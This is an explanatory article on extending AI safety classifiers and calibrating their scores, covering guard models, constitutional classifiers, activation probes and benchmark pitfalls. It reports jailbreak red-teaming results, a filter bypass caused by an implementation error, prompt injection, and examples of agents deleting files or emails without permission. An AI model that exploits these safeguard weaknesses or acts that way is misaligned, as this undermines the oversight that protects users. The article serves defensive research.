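# Extending jailbreak classifiers to general AI safety, and calibrating their scores

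## What a jailbreak classifier does, and what it means to extend and calibrate one

A jailbreak classifier is an automated filter that runs alongside an AI model. It checks what users ask and what the model answers, and it blocks exchanges in which someone is extracting help that the model should refuse. Developers train language models to refuse such requests, but a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past this training. The broader term "safety classifier" covers any automated system that scores a prompt, an answer, a conversation or the record of an AI agent's actions for harm, whether or not anyone is attempting a jailbreak. How well a jailbreak classifier can do this broader job is a practical question for anyone who runs one, as is whether its scores mean what its operators think they mean.

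### From prompt to decision

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how toxic a common pesticide is. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a setup in which the application sends the prompt to the chatbot and the classifier at the same time. The classifier labels the prompt, and the application uses the label to decide whether to continue the conversation. If it continues, the chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the application forwards each token to the classifier as it appears. Most open classifiers check only finished answers, so the user either waits for the result or sees the answer before it has been checked.

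The answer needs its own check because the prompt may show no sign of harm. As Lenin, Sangameswaran and S point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), an innocent question about pesticide toxicity can produce an answer that turns into a synthesis route after several paragraphs.

The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each token. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) shows these scores word by word for a sample answer, a set of laboratory instructions. The score stays at or below 0.08 for the first seven words. It jumps to 0.69 at the eighth, where a quantity appears, drops to 0.24 at the next, and later stays mostly above 0.6. The simplest way to turn these scores into a decision is to stop the answer at the first score above a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.6 would have stopped this answer at the eighth word, and a threshold of 0.9 would have stopped it seven words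 later.

HaloGuard 2.0 uses another rule, which stops an answer if a single token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The single-token threshold lets the rule catch a harmful answer only a word or two long, and the two-token condition catches gradual drift without reacting to every isolated spike.

The application determines what happens after a flag. It can end the answer, replace the rest with something harmless, or let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer. It can also send the request to a weaker model. When the checks on Anthropic's Fable models block certain biology or cybersecurity requests, a weaker Opus model takes over, according to the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The software that acts on a flag can fail even when the classifier works. In tests of Anthropic's 2025 system, one participant seemed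 to have beaten it completely, but Sharma and colleagues traced the success to an implementation error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

### Guard models, constitutions and probes

Classifiers of this kind come in three main designs, which overlap more than the names suggest.

A guard model is a separate language model that developers train or prompt to act as a safety classifier. It receives the prompt, or the prompt and the answer, together with instructions, and it generates a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how to get a probability from this. Before it generates a word, a language model computes a raw score *z* for every candidate. One takes the scores for the two label words and ignores the rest:

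p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

The result lies between 0 and 1, like a probability of harm, but the formula does not ensure that it matches how often cases with that score are harmful.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that checking every exchange with a second model about as capable as the one it guards could double running costs. Small guards are much cheaper. HaloGuard 2.0 has 0.8 billion parameters and adds 0.37 milliseconds per token to each answer when one high-end processor handles 64 answers at once. But a guard that receives the answer may not use it. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 on matched pairs, in which the same prompt has one safe and one unsafe answer, and it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. Nearly all the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the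 first word, so it had learned to judge by the prompt. They had to train it again, on answers built around its own errors, to correct this.

A classifier trained from a constitution differs from other classifiers in where its training data come from. The constitution is a set of written rules that lists both forbidden and permitted content. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons example, it forbids purifying restricted chemicals and permits explaining high-school chemistry. A language model that was not trained to refuse writes requests and answers for every category. Automated steps then translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and developers fine-tune a classifier on the result. To change what the classifier catches, developers edit the rules and generate new data, which is much faster than collecting and labelling examples by hand. The classifier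 reads the same text as any other guard model of its size and takes about as much compute to run. HaloGuard 2.0 is both a guard model and a classifier of this kind, since its English training data follow a constitution of 46 policies.

An activation probe does not process the text as text. While a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, at every token, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe multiplies the activations *x* at each of *n* tokens by learned weights *w*, averages the results, adds a constant *b*, squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ, and flags the text if the outcome exceeds a threshold τ:

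σ( (1/n) Σ w·x + b ) > τ

A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations it reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the successor to Anthropic's 2025 system, compares a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, with a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the classifier needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

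Only someone with access to a model's internals can build a probe for it, and the probe works only on that model. Kramár and colleagues also found probes fragile under distribution shift, when a classifier is used on data that differs from its training data. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report a probe that caught more cyber misuse than a monitor that used a separate language model, Kimi K3, to read the text. They divided records of AI agents at work into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, and the monitor caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an additional processor slowed the system's output by 0.6%. The probe had learned from over a million chunks that language models labelled under the developer's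 own cyber policy, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with that policy. Even so, the gap is large enough that the older description of probes as needing little compute but being somewhat less accurate no longer holds for a well-trained probe on the kind of data it was trained on.

### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers to defend against universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that gets a model to answer the vast majority of questions in a field in detail. It could guide a non-expert through every step of a long process such as making a weapon, whereas an isolated lapse would reveal only one fact. The classifiers targeted only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

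The published results come from two versions of the system, and their figures are easy to confuse. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for the prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying, but none got the model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype would have been unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site.

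The often-quoted small increases in compute and refusals come from a later version, which ran on a smaller model and covered only chemical weapons. It increased compute by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's own summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the increase in refusals as not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifier cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. When Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week, 339 people attacked it and one found a universal jailbreak.

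### Directions of extension

"Extending" such a classifier can mean several different things, and success at one says little about the others.

Extending a classifier usually means adding topics, such as going from chemical weapons to cyberattacks or self-harm. Each new topic needs its own boundary. In cybersecurity, the policy that Alfano and colleagues use treats writing a patch as always harmless, stealing credentials as always harmful, and scanning a network as harmful only if the purpose is harmful. Covering more topics probably also increases false refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved 2025 method to the full CBRN constitution instead of the chemical one, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of production traffic. That is not quite the same measure as the 0.38-point rise, and the constitutions may differ in more than breadth, but the difference is in the expected direction.

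A classifier can also be given text from new sources. An agent's context includes web pages, documents and the output of software tools, any of which may contain instructions that an outsider planted. Anthropic states that its checks on Fable models cover files, search results and stored memory, so content the user never typed can trigger a block. The answers a classifier checks can also come from different models. Liu and colleagues ran one guard, Llama-Guard, on answers from ten chatbots. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 10.5 points on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4 points on answers from Solar.

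Format matters too, because a guard trained on one format often fails on others, even when the harm is identical. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an intention to leak protected data, which can appear as a plain request, as one tool call buried in a long agent record, or as a disclosure by one agent in a group.

The largest extension is to failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent deleting files nobody asked it to delete, a model misleading its user, or a chatbot encouraging someone in distress. Detection is easier in one way because nobody is disguising a request. But there may be no forbidden request to find, and whether an action is harmful can depend on facts outside the text, such as what the user had authorised. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new rules could adapt a constitution to threats from misaligned models, though their experiments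 cover only weapons. Lenin and colleagues exclude tool calls and actions from HaloGuard 2.0's scope unless they appear as text in an answer.

Projects tend to extend a classifier in several of these ways at once. The cyber probe covers a new topic and a new format, and it applies to the agent's behaviour as well as the user's requests. Its good result therefore does not show which of these extensions was easy.

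### Error rates

Two rates describe a classifier at a given threshold. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

Even when a classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, the share of its flags that are mistaken depends heavily on the base rate, the fraction of requests that are harmful. Given 100,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, a classifier with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% flags 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones, so roughly five flags in six are mistaken. On a test set of the same size in which 10,000 requests are harmful, it flags 9,500 harmful requests and 450 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty is mistaken.

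AUROC is another measure, and it needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, written P(f(X⁺) > f(X⁻)) in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a study of classifier probabilities. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 means no ability to tell the classes apart, and 1 means perfect separation.

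AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) illustrates this with a cancer model. If all the model's probabilities were divided by 100, its AUROC would stay the same, but a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

### Two senses of calibration

People who work on safety classifiers use "calibration" for two different properties.

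A classifier is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often requests turn out to be harmful. If it gives 1,000 requests a score of 0.8 and careful reviewers find about 800 of them harmful, it is calibrated at that score. If the reviewers find only 300, it is overconfident.

Threshold calibration means choosing the cut-off so that the classifier flags no more than an intended share of harmless traffic. An operator who will accept a false-positive rate of 0.1% can run the classifier on 10,000 harmless conversations, sort the scores, and put the cut-off just below the tenth highest. It doesn't matter whether the cut-off is 0.35 or 0.97. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate classifiers in this sense, setting them to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The false-positive rate is guaranteed only for traffic like the sample. Alfano and colleagues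 set their threshold to flag at most 5% of benign records that they had chosen to be challenging, so the share of everyday work it flags may differ.

A classifier's scores can be calibrated even if its threshold is not. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests score 0.6 and the rest score 0. If exactly 600 of those scoring 0.6 are harmful, and none of those scoring 0 are, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But an operator who sets the threshold at 0.5 because it seems natural will flag 400 of the 99,400 harmless requests, or 0.4%, which is four times a false-positive budget of 0.1%.

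The reverse happens when the base rate changes. Suppose 80% of the requests that score 0.8 are harmful in a test set where half of all requests are harmful, and the classifier then runs on traffic where only one request in 1,000 is. If harmful and harmless requests each look the same as in the test set, the threshold still flags the same share of harmless requests, so it remains calibrated. But by Bayes' rule, only about 0.4% of the requests that score 0.8 are now harmful.

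Good calibration in either sense is also not evidence that a classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A classifier that gives every request the same score, the base rate of harmful requests, is calibrated but useless for telling them apart. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes the opposite problem, in which a model scores every negative case just below 0.5 and every positive case just above it, so the scores separate the two groups perfectly but are useless as probabilities.

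An operator who only blocks or allows at one cut-off can tolerate inaccurate probabilities if the cut-off is right. But many systems block automatically at high scores, allow automatically at low ones and send the rest to a reviewer. Pham and colleagues point out that this routing relies on the probabilities themselves. They also found that every public guard they tested had badly miscalibrated scores on at least one format it had not been trained for. Someone who moves a chat classifier to agent records therefore has to recheck whether 0.8 still means 80% and whether the old cut-off still flags only the intended share of harmless records.

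## Defining what the classifier should catch

An insult typed at a chatbot counts as harmful if the operator wants to catch abusive users, but not if the operator wants to catch people asking for dangerous help. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on the first version of the HaloGuard guard model, uses the second definition. Its classifier gives a bare insult a score near zero because the insult contains no request. That score is correct under this definition, but the classifier would let insults through if an operator installed it to stop abuse.

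Calibration also depends on the definition, since it compares scores with how often cases turn out to be harmful. A score of 0.8 can't be right or wrong until a written rule settles which cases count as harmful. Anyone who extends a classifier to a new kind of harm therefore has to define that harm before calibrating the scores, because the old definition may not cover it. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes emails without the user's permission. Rules for agents would forbid this, but a list of harmful content or cyberattacks may have no category for it.

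### From written rules to labelled examples

A classifier's rules are easiest to write when an accepted definition of the harm already exists. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons constitution covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any chemical on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most harms have no such list. *HaloGuard 1.0* defines 29 harmful policies and 17 harmless ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. It also gives policies a risk tier, which determines how much legitimate use the classifier should allow. The allowance is narrow for chemical weapons and broad for drugs and fraud.

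The next step is to list harmless content that resembles each harm. For arson, the HaloGuard constitution lists words that both arsonists and investigators use, such as "accelerant", and the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with the crime, such as forensic work and fire-science teaching.

A list of harmless topics can help a classifier catch attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers with and without examples generated from such a list, and included a pool of ordinary harmless text in both versions. The examples from the list improved robustness against jailbreaks by over 40%. This is probably because a classifier that gives innocent chemistry questions high scores needs a high threshold to keep false refusals down, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

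Their list uses "harmless" to mean "not about chemical weapons", so it includes building a gun, creating a phishing scam and planning a school shooting. The developers trained the classifier to give such requests low scores, so if an operator used it unchanged as a general safety filter, it would miss most of what the filter is meant to catch. Developers who want to extend the classifier would have to relabel some of the old training data as harmful before adding it to a broader set.

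Once the rules and neighbours are written down, a language model generates the examples. For HaloGuard, the model writes a harmful request together with a harmless one that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose, such as legal, historical or forensic work. Harmless neighbours make up 47.9% of the resulting 1.26 million records, and harmful requests make up 35%.

Developers label each generated example according to the instruction that produced it, so if they asked for a harmful request, they label the result harmful. This takes almost no effort, but the label can be wrong when the generating model doesn't follow the instruction. HaloGuard's developers therefore had a second model compare most records with the constitution and rewrite those that didn't match it. They also asked a model to justify the labels, and flagged records for which it could not. Benign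 examples that closely resemble harmful ones help only if their labels are right. Sharma and colleagues left the data from automated attacks out of their improved system because its supposedly benign examples were so close to the forbidden categories that they added noise.

Human reviewers are needed here, and Mo and colleagues give some idea of how much work they would have. They had models from three companies label 32,460 conversations, and accepted a label only if all three agreed on the verdict and the kind of harm. The models disagreed on 12,327 conversations (38%), and human reviewers decided these using written definitions and example cases. Some of the disagreements must have been only about the kind of harm, so the share of doubtful verdicts is smaller. People reviewed only the disputed cases, so any error that all three models shared is still in the data.

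In technical fields, the reviewers need to be specialists. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifier wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which is written at graduate level. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness, so the mistakes probably came more from a lack of chemistry knowledge than from a poor rule. A reviewer without that knowledge would be prone to the same mistakes, and the labels would then contain them. The constitution can also be improved after training. In preliminary experiments, the developers reduced false alarms by adding harmless categories that an earlier version had refused too often, then retraining.

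### Four tiers of cybersecurity use

Cybersecurity is a hard case because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Anthropic's published scheme for its Claude Fable 5 model sorts such activities into four tiers. "Dual use" in the tier names means useful for both attack and defence.

| Tier | Examples | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, exfiltration of stolen data | Block all of it |
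| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, privilege escalation | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, reverse-engineering malware | Allow it |

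The low-risk tier largely overlaps with what Anthropic calls the safety margin, which consists of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

Training or calibrating a classifier with a single harm score requires reducing the four tiers to one yes-or-no label, and the choice of label changes what the score means. Suppose 1,000 requests score 0.6, and reviewers rate 100 of them prohibited, 200 high-risk, 300 low-risk and 400 benign. If "harmful" means only prohibited, 10% of the requests are harmful. If it also includes high-risk use, 30% are. The share matches the score only if "harmful" includes low-risk use as well, which brings it to 60%.

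That broadest label is probably still the wrong one to train on. Anthropic does not consider low-risk use highly concerning, and blocks much of it only as a precaution. If developers label this use harmful, they have to relabel the data and retrain the classifier each time they want to change how cautious it is. They can instead keep the label narrow and add the precaution by lowering the classifier's threshold, which they can adjust at any time.

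Some labels in this scheme also go out of date. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but let it find the rest, since defenders gain from knowing what to fix. A request that reviewers correctly labelled high-risk may therefore become low-risk within months as other models improve.

The correct tier can also depend on the user's authorisation, which is a deeper problem. For example, a user might ask for a script that copies a customer database from one server to another. This is ordinary IT work, in the benign tier, if an administrator is moving the company's own data, but prohibited exfiltration if an intruder is stealing it. A tester hired by the company to show that the data could be taken falls somewhere between. Penetration testing is in the high-risk tier, but Anthropic prohibits some techniques, including data exfiltration,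 even though it acknowledges that defenders use them regularly.

All three people can send the same words. A classifier that reads only those words has to give all three the same score, however it is trained. If 95 of every 100 people who send this request are administrators and five are intruders, the calibrated score is 0.05. That score is accurate, but any threshold either blocks all 100 or lets all 100 through.

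Surrounding text can help, since a long conversation may reveal whose server it is. A user's bare claim to have permission helps much less, because an intruder can type it too. If nine in ten administrators and nine in ten intruders make the claim, it doesn't change the odds that the user is an intruder. HaloGuard's developers added claims of authorisation to both harmful and harmless requests in their data, so that the classifier could not treat the claim as a sign of either.

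Evidence from outside the text, such as a verified account or a signed contract with the system's owner, would establish whether a request comes from a legitimate tester. Anthropic's plan for the high-risk tier relies on this kind of evidence. Until Anthropic has the access controls, it blocks legitimate testers along with everyone else.

### Fixed lists and run-time policies

A classifier with a fixed list of harm categories learns its definition of harm in training. Developers can instead write the policy as text and give it to the classifier at run time, along with the case to judge. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to work this way. They report that these models are more accurate than fixed-list guards even on the traditional categories, and competitive with leading reasoning models on free-form policies.

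Several systems combine the two approaches. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard with a default list that operators can extend, narrow or replace. The guard in *SingGuard* (2026) has more than 80 built-in risk types and allows similar changes. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request specify which categories are active and how sensitive the check is.

This approach makes a classifier easier to extend. A bank can forbid its chatbot to recommend particular shares, and a hospital can allow discussion of lethal doses, without training a model.

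But the operator has to supply the right policy, and the classifier has to apply it. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that uses context from the calling application to select a policy from an editable tree, then judges the case under that policy. It picks the right place in the tree 93.10% of the time. In the remaining 7% or so, it may judge a case by rules that don't apply, though the verdict can still be correct by chance. Even when the policy is right, the classifier may not apply it. *AdaGuard* (2026), which tests guards on user-defined rules, notes that Qwen3Guard accepts a policy as context but keeps its fixed categories. An operator could add a rule that has no effect and get no error message.

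Calibration is also harder when the policy is supplied at run time. With a fixed list of categories, the label depends only on the case, so developers can collect labelled examples of each category and tune the thresholds in advance. HaloGuard 1.0, for example, has a separate threshold for each label, set on held-out data. With a run-time policy, the label depends on both the case and the policy, and there are no labelled examples for a rule an operator has just written. Even if 80% of the cases that scored 0.8 were violations under the test policies, that may not hold under the new rule. *AdaGuard* includes guards that return one probability per rule, and counts any rule as broken at 0.5 or above. That is reasonable for comparing guards, but it doesn't show an operator how many harmless requests each rule will block.

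For harms where a miss could be catastrophic, these drawbacks seem to favour a fixed definition that developers have tested at length. Run-time policies are suitable when rules differ between operators and a mistake would do little harm. An operator who writes a run-time policy for a serious harm needs at least a few hundred cases labelled under that policy's exact wording.

### What a safe/unsafe label hides

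Researchers who compare guards find that no two lists of harms match. One dataset has "violence and physical harm" where another has "violence, aiding and abetting", and some datasets record only whether a case is safe. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve datasets and measured calibration only on the safe/unsafe verdict, because the differing categories made anything finer hard to compare. *AdaGuard* likewise reduces several guards' outputs to a yes or no, and counts Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as a violation. Another study could count it as safe and get different error rates from the same guard.

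Mo and colleagues instead merged the category lists of nine datasets into 15 categories and relabelled every conversation, which provides information that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out. They measured how well classifiers named the categories using F1, averaged over the categories. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall and runs from 0 to 100.

| Guard, without further training | Safe/unsafe accuracy | Average category F1 |
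|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.0% | 3.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 76.1% | 26.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 63.7% | 40.8 |

ShieldGemma is the worst of the three at judging whether content is safe but the best at identifying the category of harm. Llama Guard judges safety correctly in seven cases out of ten but almost never names the harm using this list's categories. The scores are low partly because the list was new to the models. After training on it, Llama Guard reached 68.8 and Qwen3Guard 70.5. Still, an operator who sends self-harm cases to a counsellor and fraud cases to an investigator needs correct categories as soon as the guard is installed.

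Merging everything into one label can also hide miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 1,000 requests score 0.8, half of them about hate speech and half about finance. If 95% of the hate speech requests and 65% of the finance requests are harmful, then 80% of all the requests are harmful and the score looks perfectly calibrated. But if a bank used the guard on finance requests, 35% of those flagged at that score would be harmless.

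In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to replace researchers' improvised lists with rules already in force. They gathered more than 150 policy documents from eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. They used GPT-4o to help extract over 1,000 specific rules, which they grouped into more than 400 categories. They then had models with weak safety training write examples that broke each rule, and made harmless versions of these on the same topics, giving over 100,000 examples in all. Tying the rules to a domain matters because a privacy violation in human resources differs from one on a social network.

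The performance of the 19 guards tested varied widely by domain. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity but 5.3 on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act. WildGuard, one of the stronger guards, ranged from 86.5 on finance to 55.0 on code. Newer versions were not better at everything. On Instagram's rules, Llama Guard's average F1 rose from about 29 in the first version to about 61 in the fourth, but its F1 on hate speech fell from 77.7 in the third version to 73.4 in the fourth.

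Llama Guard 4's score of 5.3 shows that a good score on one definition of harm is poor evidence of how a guard will do on another. It doesn't show that the guard is broken, since its developers trained it on their own list of harms and nothing suggests that they meant it to enforce the AI Act. The benchmark is also limited, because most of its policies come from Western institutions and global platforms. Kang and colleagues reported only yes-or-no verdicts, because some commercial guards don't provide probabilities and they saw no clear evidence that the other guards' probabilities were calibrated.

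### When the labels are wrong

A good definition is of little use if the labels don't follow it. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a manual check of 40 answers that HarmBench, a widely used test of harmful behaviour, had marked as harmful. Only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

The effect on a measured error rate can be worked out. Let *q* be the share of answers labelled harmful that really are harmful by the strict test, *m* the share of those that the classifier misses, and *f* the share of the wrongly labelled answers that it flags. Then

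measured miss rate = q·m + (1 − q)(1 − f)

Here *q* is 3/40, or 0.075. A good classifier that misses 5% of the truly harmful answers and flags 10% of the wrongly labelled ones would have a measured miss rate of 0.075 × 0.05 + 0.925 × 0.90, or about 84%. A crude classifier that also misses 5% of the truly harmful answers but flags 95% of the wrongly labelled ones would have a measured miss rate of 5%, so the benchmark would rank it far above the good one.

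With a sample of only forty answers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 20%. But even at 20%, the good classifier would appear to miss 73%. The audit also covered only answers marked harmful, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous answers the grader marked safe.

Calibrated scores have the same problem as the labels they are calibrated to. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated to the grader's labels, and the answers the grader labels "safe" contain no real harm, then only about 7% of the answers that score 0.9 would be harmful by the strict test.

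Tehabsim and colleagues responded by counting how many attack prompts a detector catches, and they don't claim to measure harm prevented. It is usually clear whether a prompt came from a collection of attacks, so this label is much more reliable. The drawback is that a prompt that would have produced nonsense counts as much as one that would have produced working instructions.

HaloGuard 1.0's developers also re-examined 1,420 of their classifier's apparent mistakes on public benchmarks and judged 731 of them (51.5%) to be errors in the benchmark. Among the prompts labeled harmful that the classifier had apparently missed, they judged 77% to be harmless, including a request for a joke about men and one for a plan for world domination. They attributed only 3% of its apparent false alarms to benchmark errors. Correcting the labels cut the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

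Benchmarks do seem to over-label jokes and hyperbole as harmful, but the size of the correction is questionable. The developers judged the cases by their own constitution, which the classifier had been trained to follow. For example, they relabeled a Spanish request for help stalking someone's photos on Facebook as "safe" because looking at public photos is legal, but an operator worried about harassment might well disagree. They also re-examined only the cases where the classifier and the benchmark differed, so they would have missed any jokes that both wrongly labeled harmful. Reviewing a random sample of all the prompts would have caught such errors.

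## Testing whether a classifier works on harms and formats it was not trained on

Even with correct labels, a test shows little about how a classifier handles new harms if the test examples come from the same collections as the training data. Researchers usually pool several public datasets, shuffle them, train on most of the examples and test on the rest. This random split measures how well the classifier handles examples similar to its training data. Before extending a classifier, an operator needs to know how it handles topics, sources or formats missing from that data.

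### Why a random split flatters a classifier

Many public safety datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless. For example, AdvBench contains only harmful requests, and the Enron corpus contains only ordinary business emails. A classifier trained on both can score well by learning that anything formatted like an email is harmless. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets won't reveal this shortcut, because the test emails also come from Enron.

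Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples. They contain ordinary text, harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secret information, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model processes, such as an email or a tool's output. After Fomin merged two nearly identical datasets, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A simple classifier that used a language model's internal features could identify which of the 18 datasets a sample came from 96.6% of the time, compared with less than 6% for guessing.

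A classifier that cannot recognise harm at all could still reach about 90% accuracy over the whole benchmark if it recognised which dataset each sample came from and always answered with that dataset's more common label. It would be right about every sample in the 11 datasets that have only one label, about 95% of the samples in BIPIA (a large set of prompt injections), and about 50% to 91% of the samples in each of the other five datasets.

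### Holding out datasets, topics and formats

The remedy is to hold out whole groups instead of random samples. In a leave-one-dataset-out test with *K* datasets, one trains *K* classifiers. Classifier *i* trains on every dataset except *D*ᵢ, and its score comes only from *D*ᵢ:

scoreᵢ = metric( classifier trained on all datasets except *D*ᵢ , tested on *D*ᵢ )

The same procedure works for topics and formats. Holding out fraud means removing every fraud example from every dataset, and holding out agent records means removing all of them, whatever their topic. Operators need the topic test if they want a weapons classifier to cover self-harm, and the format test if they want to run a chat classifier on agent records.

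A held-out dataset with only harmful samples can't reveal false alarms, since a classifier that flags everything scores 100% on it. Testing every held-out set against the same pool of harmless text solves this. The tester sets the threshold so that the classifier flags, say, 1% of the pool, then measures how much of each harmful set it catches. The pool has to include harmless text in every format under test, or the classifier can separate harmful from harmless text by format alone. It also has to be separate from the harmless text used in training.

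Tehabsim and colleagues took harmless prompts from three sources, one curated and two closer to real chatbot traffic. They removed duplicates and any overlap between the prompts used to set the threshold and those used to test it. They also found that all the prompts in one family of attacks contained the same underlying request, so a detector could have caught the whole family by recognising that request. They rebuilt the set with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the attack, which shows whether a detector reacts to the request or to the attack.

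Each held-out set needs its own reported score. If a classifier catches 99% of one set and 43% of another, the 71% average hides how poorly it does on the second. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, shows results for each of its three datasets separately. It also gives the datasets equal weight in its ranking, because one of them supplies 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts and would otherwise dominate.

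A held-out dataset no longer shows how a classifier performs on new data once developers have used it to choose settings. For several models, Fomin chose which layer to read based on leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so the results for those models are probably slightly too high. Developers can avoid this by saving another dataset for the final test.

### Probes that learned phrasing

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained activation probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe's training data combined one harmful dataset with Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. On new samples from the same two datasets, every probe was more than 98% accurate. The researchers then tested the probes on datasets not used in training, two of them harmful (AdvBench and HarmBench) and one harmless (Dolly).

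The paper summarises the losses as 15 to 99 percentage points, but accuracy fell much more on harmful text than on harmless text. It dropped by 56 to 99 points on the two harmful sets and by 4 to 21 on Dolly, the harmless set. One probe on Gemma 3 27B went from 99.4% accuracy on familiar data to 0% on HarmBench. It still judged 89.8% of Dolly correctly because it classified nearly everything as harmless.

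To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the new prompts. Most of the false alarms disappeared when GPT-4o rephrased these prompts without changing their meaning. The table gives the share of prompts that probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca classified correctly.

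| Model | Original test data | Innocent content, original phrasing | Innocent content, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Individual words also affected the probes. XSTest is a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, and the probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. Wang and colleagues also point out that a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar data. This is weaker evidence, because although word counts are enough to separate these datasets, the probes may have used something else.

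The models themselves could recognise the harm. When the researchers asked three of them directly whether prompts were safe, they answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes probably failed to learn to detect harm because phrasing separated their two training datasets just as well.

Later work includes similar checks. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) uses tests based on word frequency, shortened harmless queries and template length to find probes that react to surface features. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on matched harmful and harmless requests.

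The collapse was this large partly because the probes had little training data, at most 500 samples from each of two datasets. Fomin also trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, but used many more datasets. When AdvBench was left out of training, Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of it, while Wang and colleagues' two probes on that model caught 15.2% and 41.7%. For HarmBench, Fomin's probe caught 42.8%, and Wang and colleagues' probes caught 7.5% and 29.0%.

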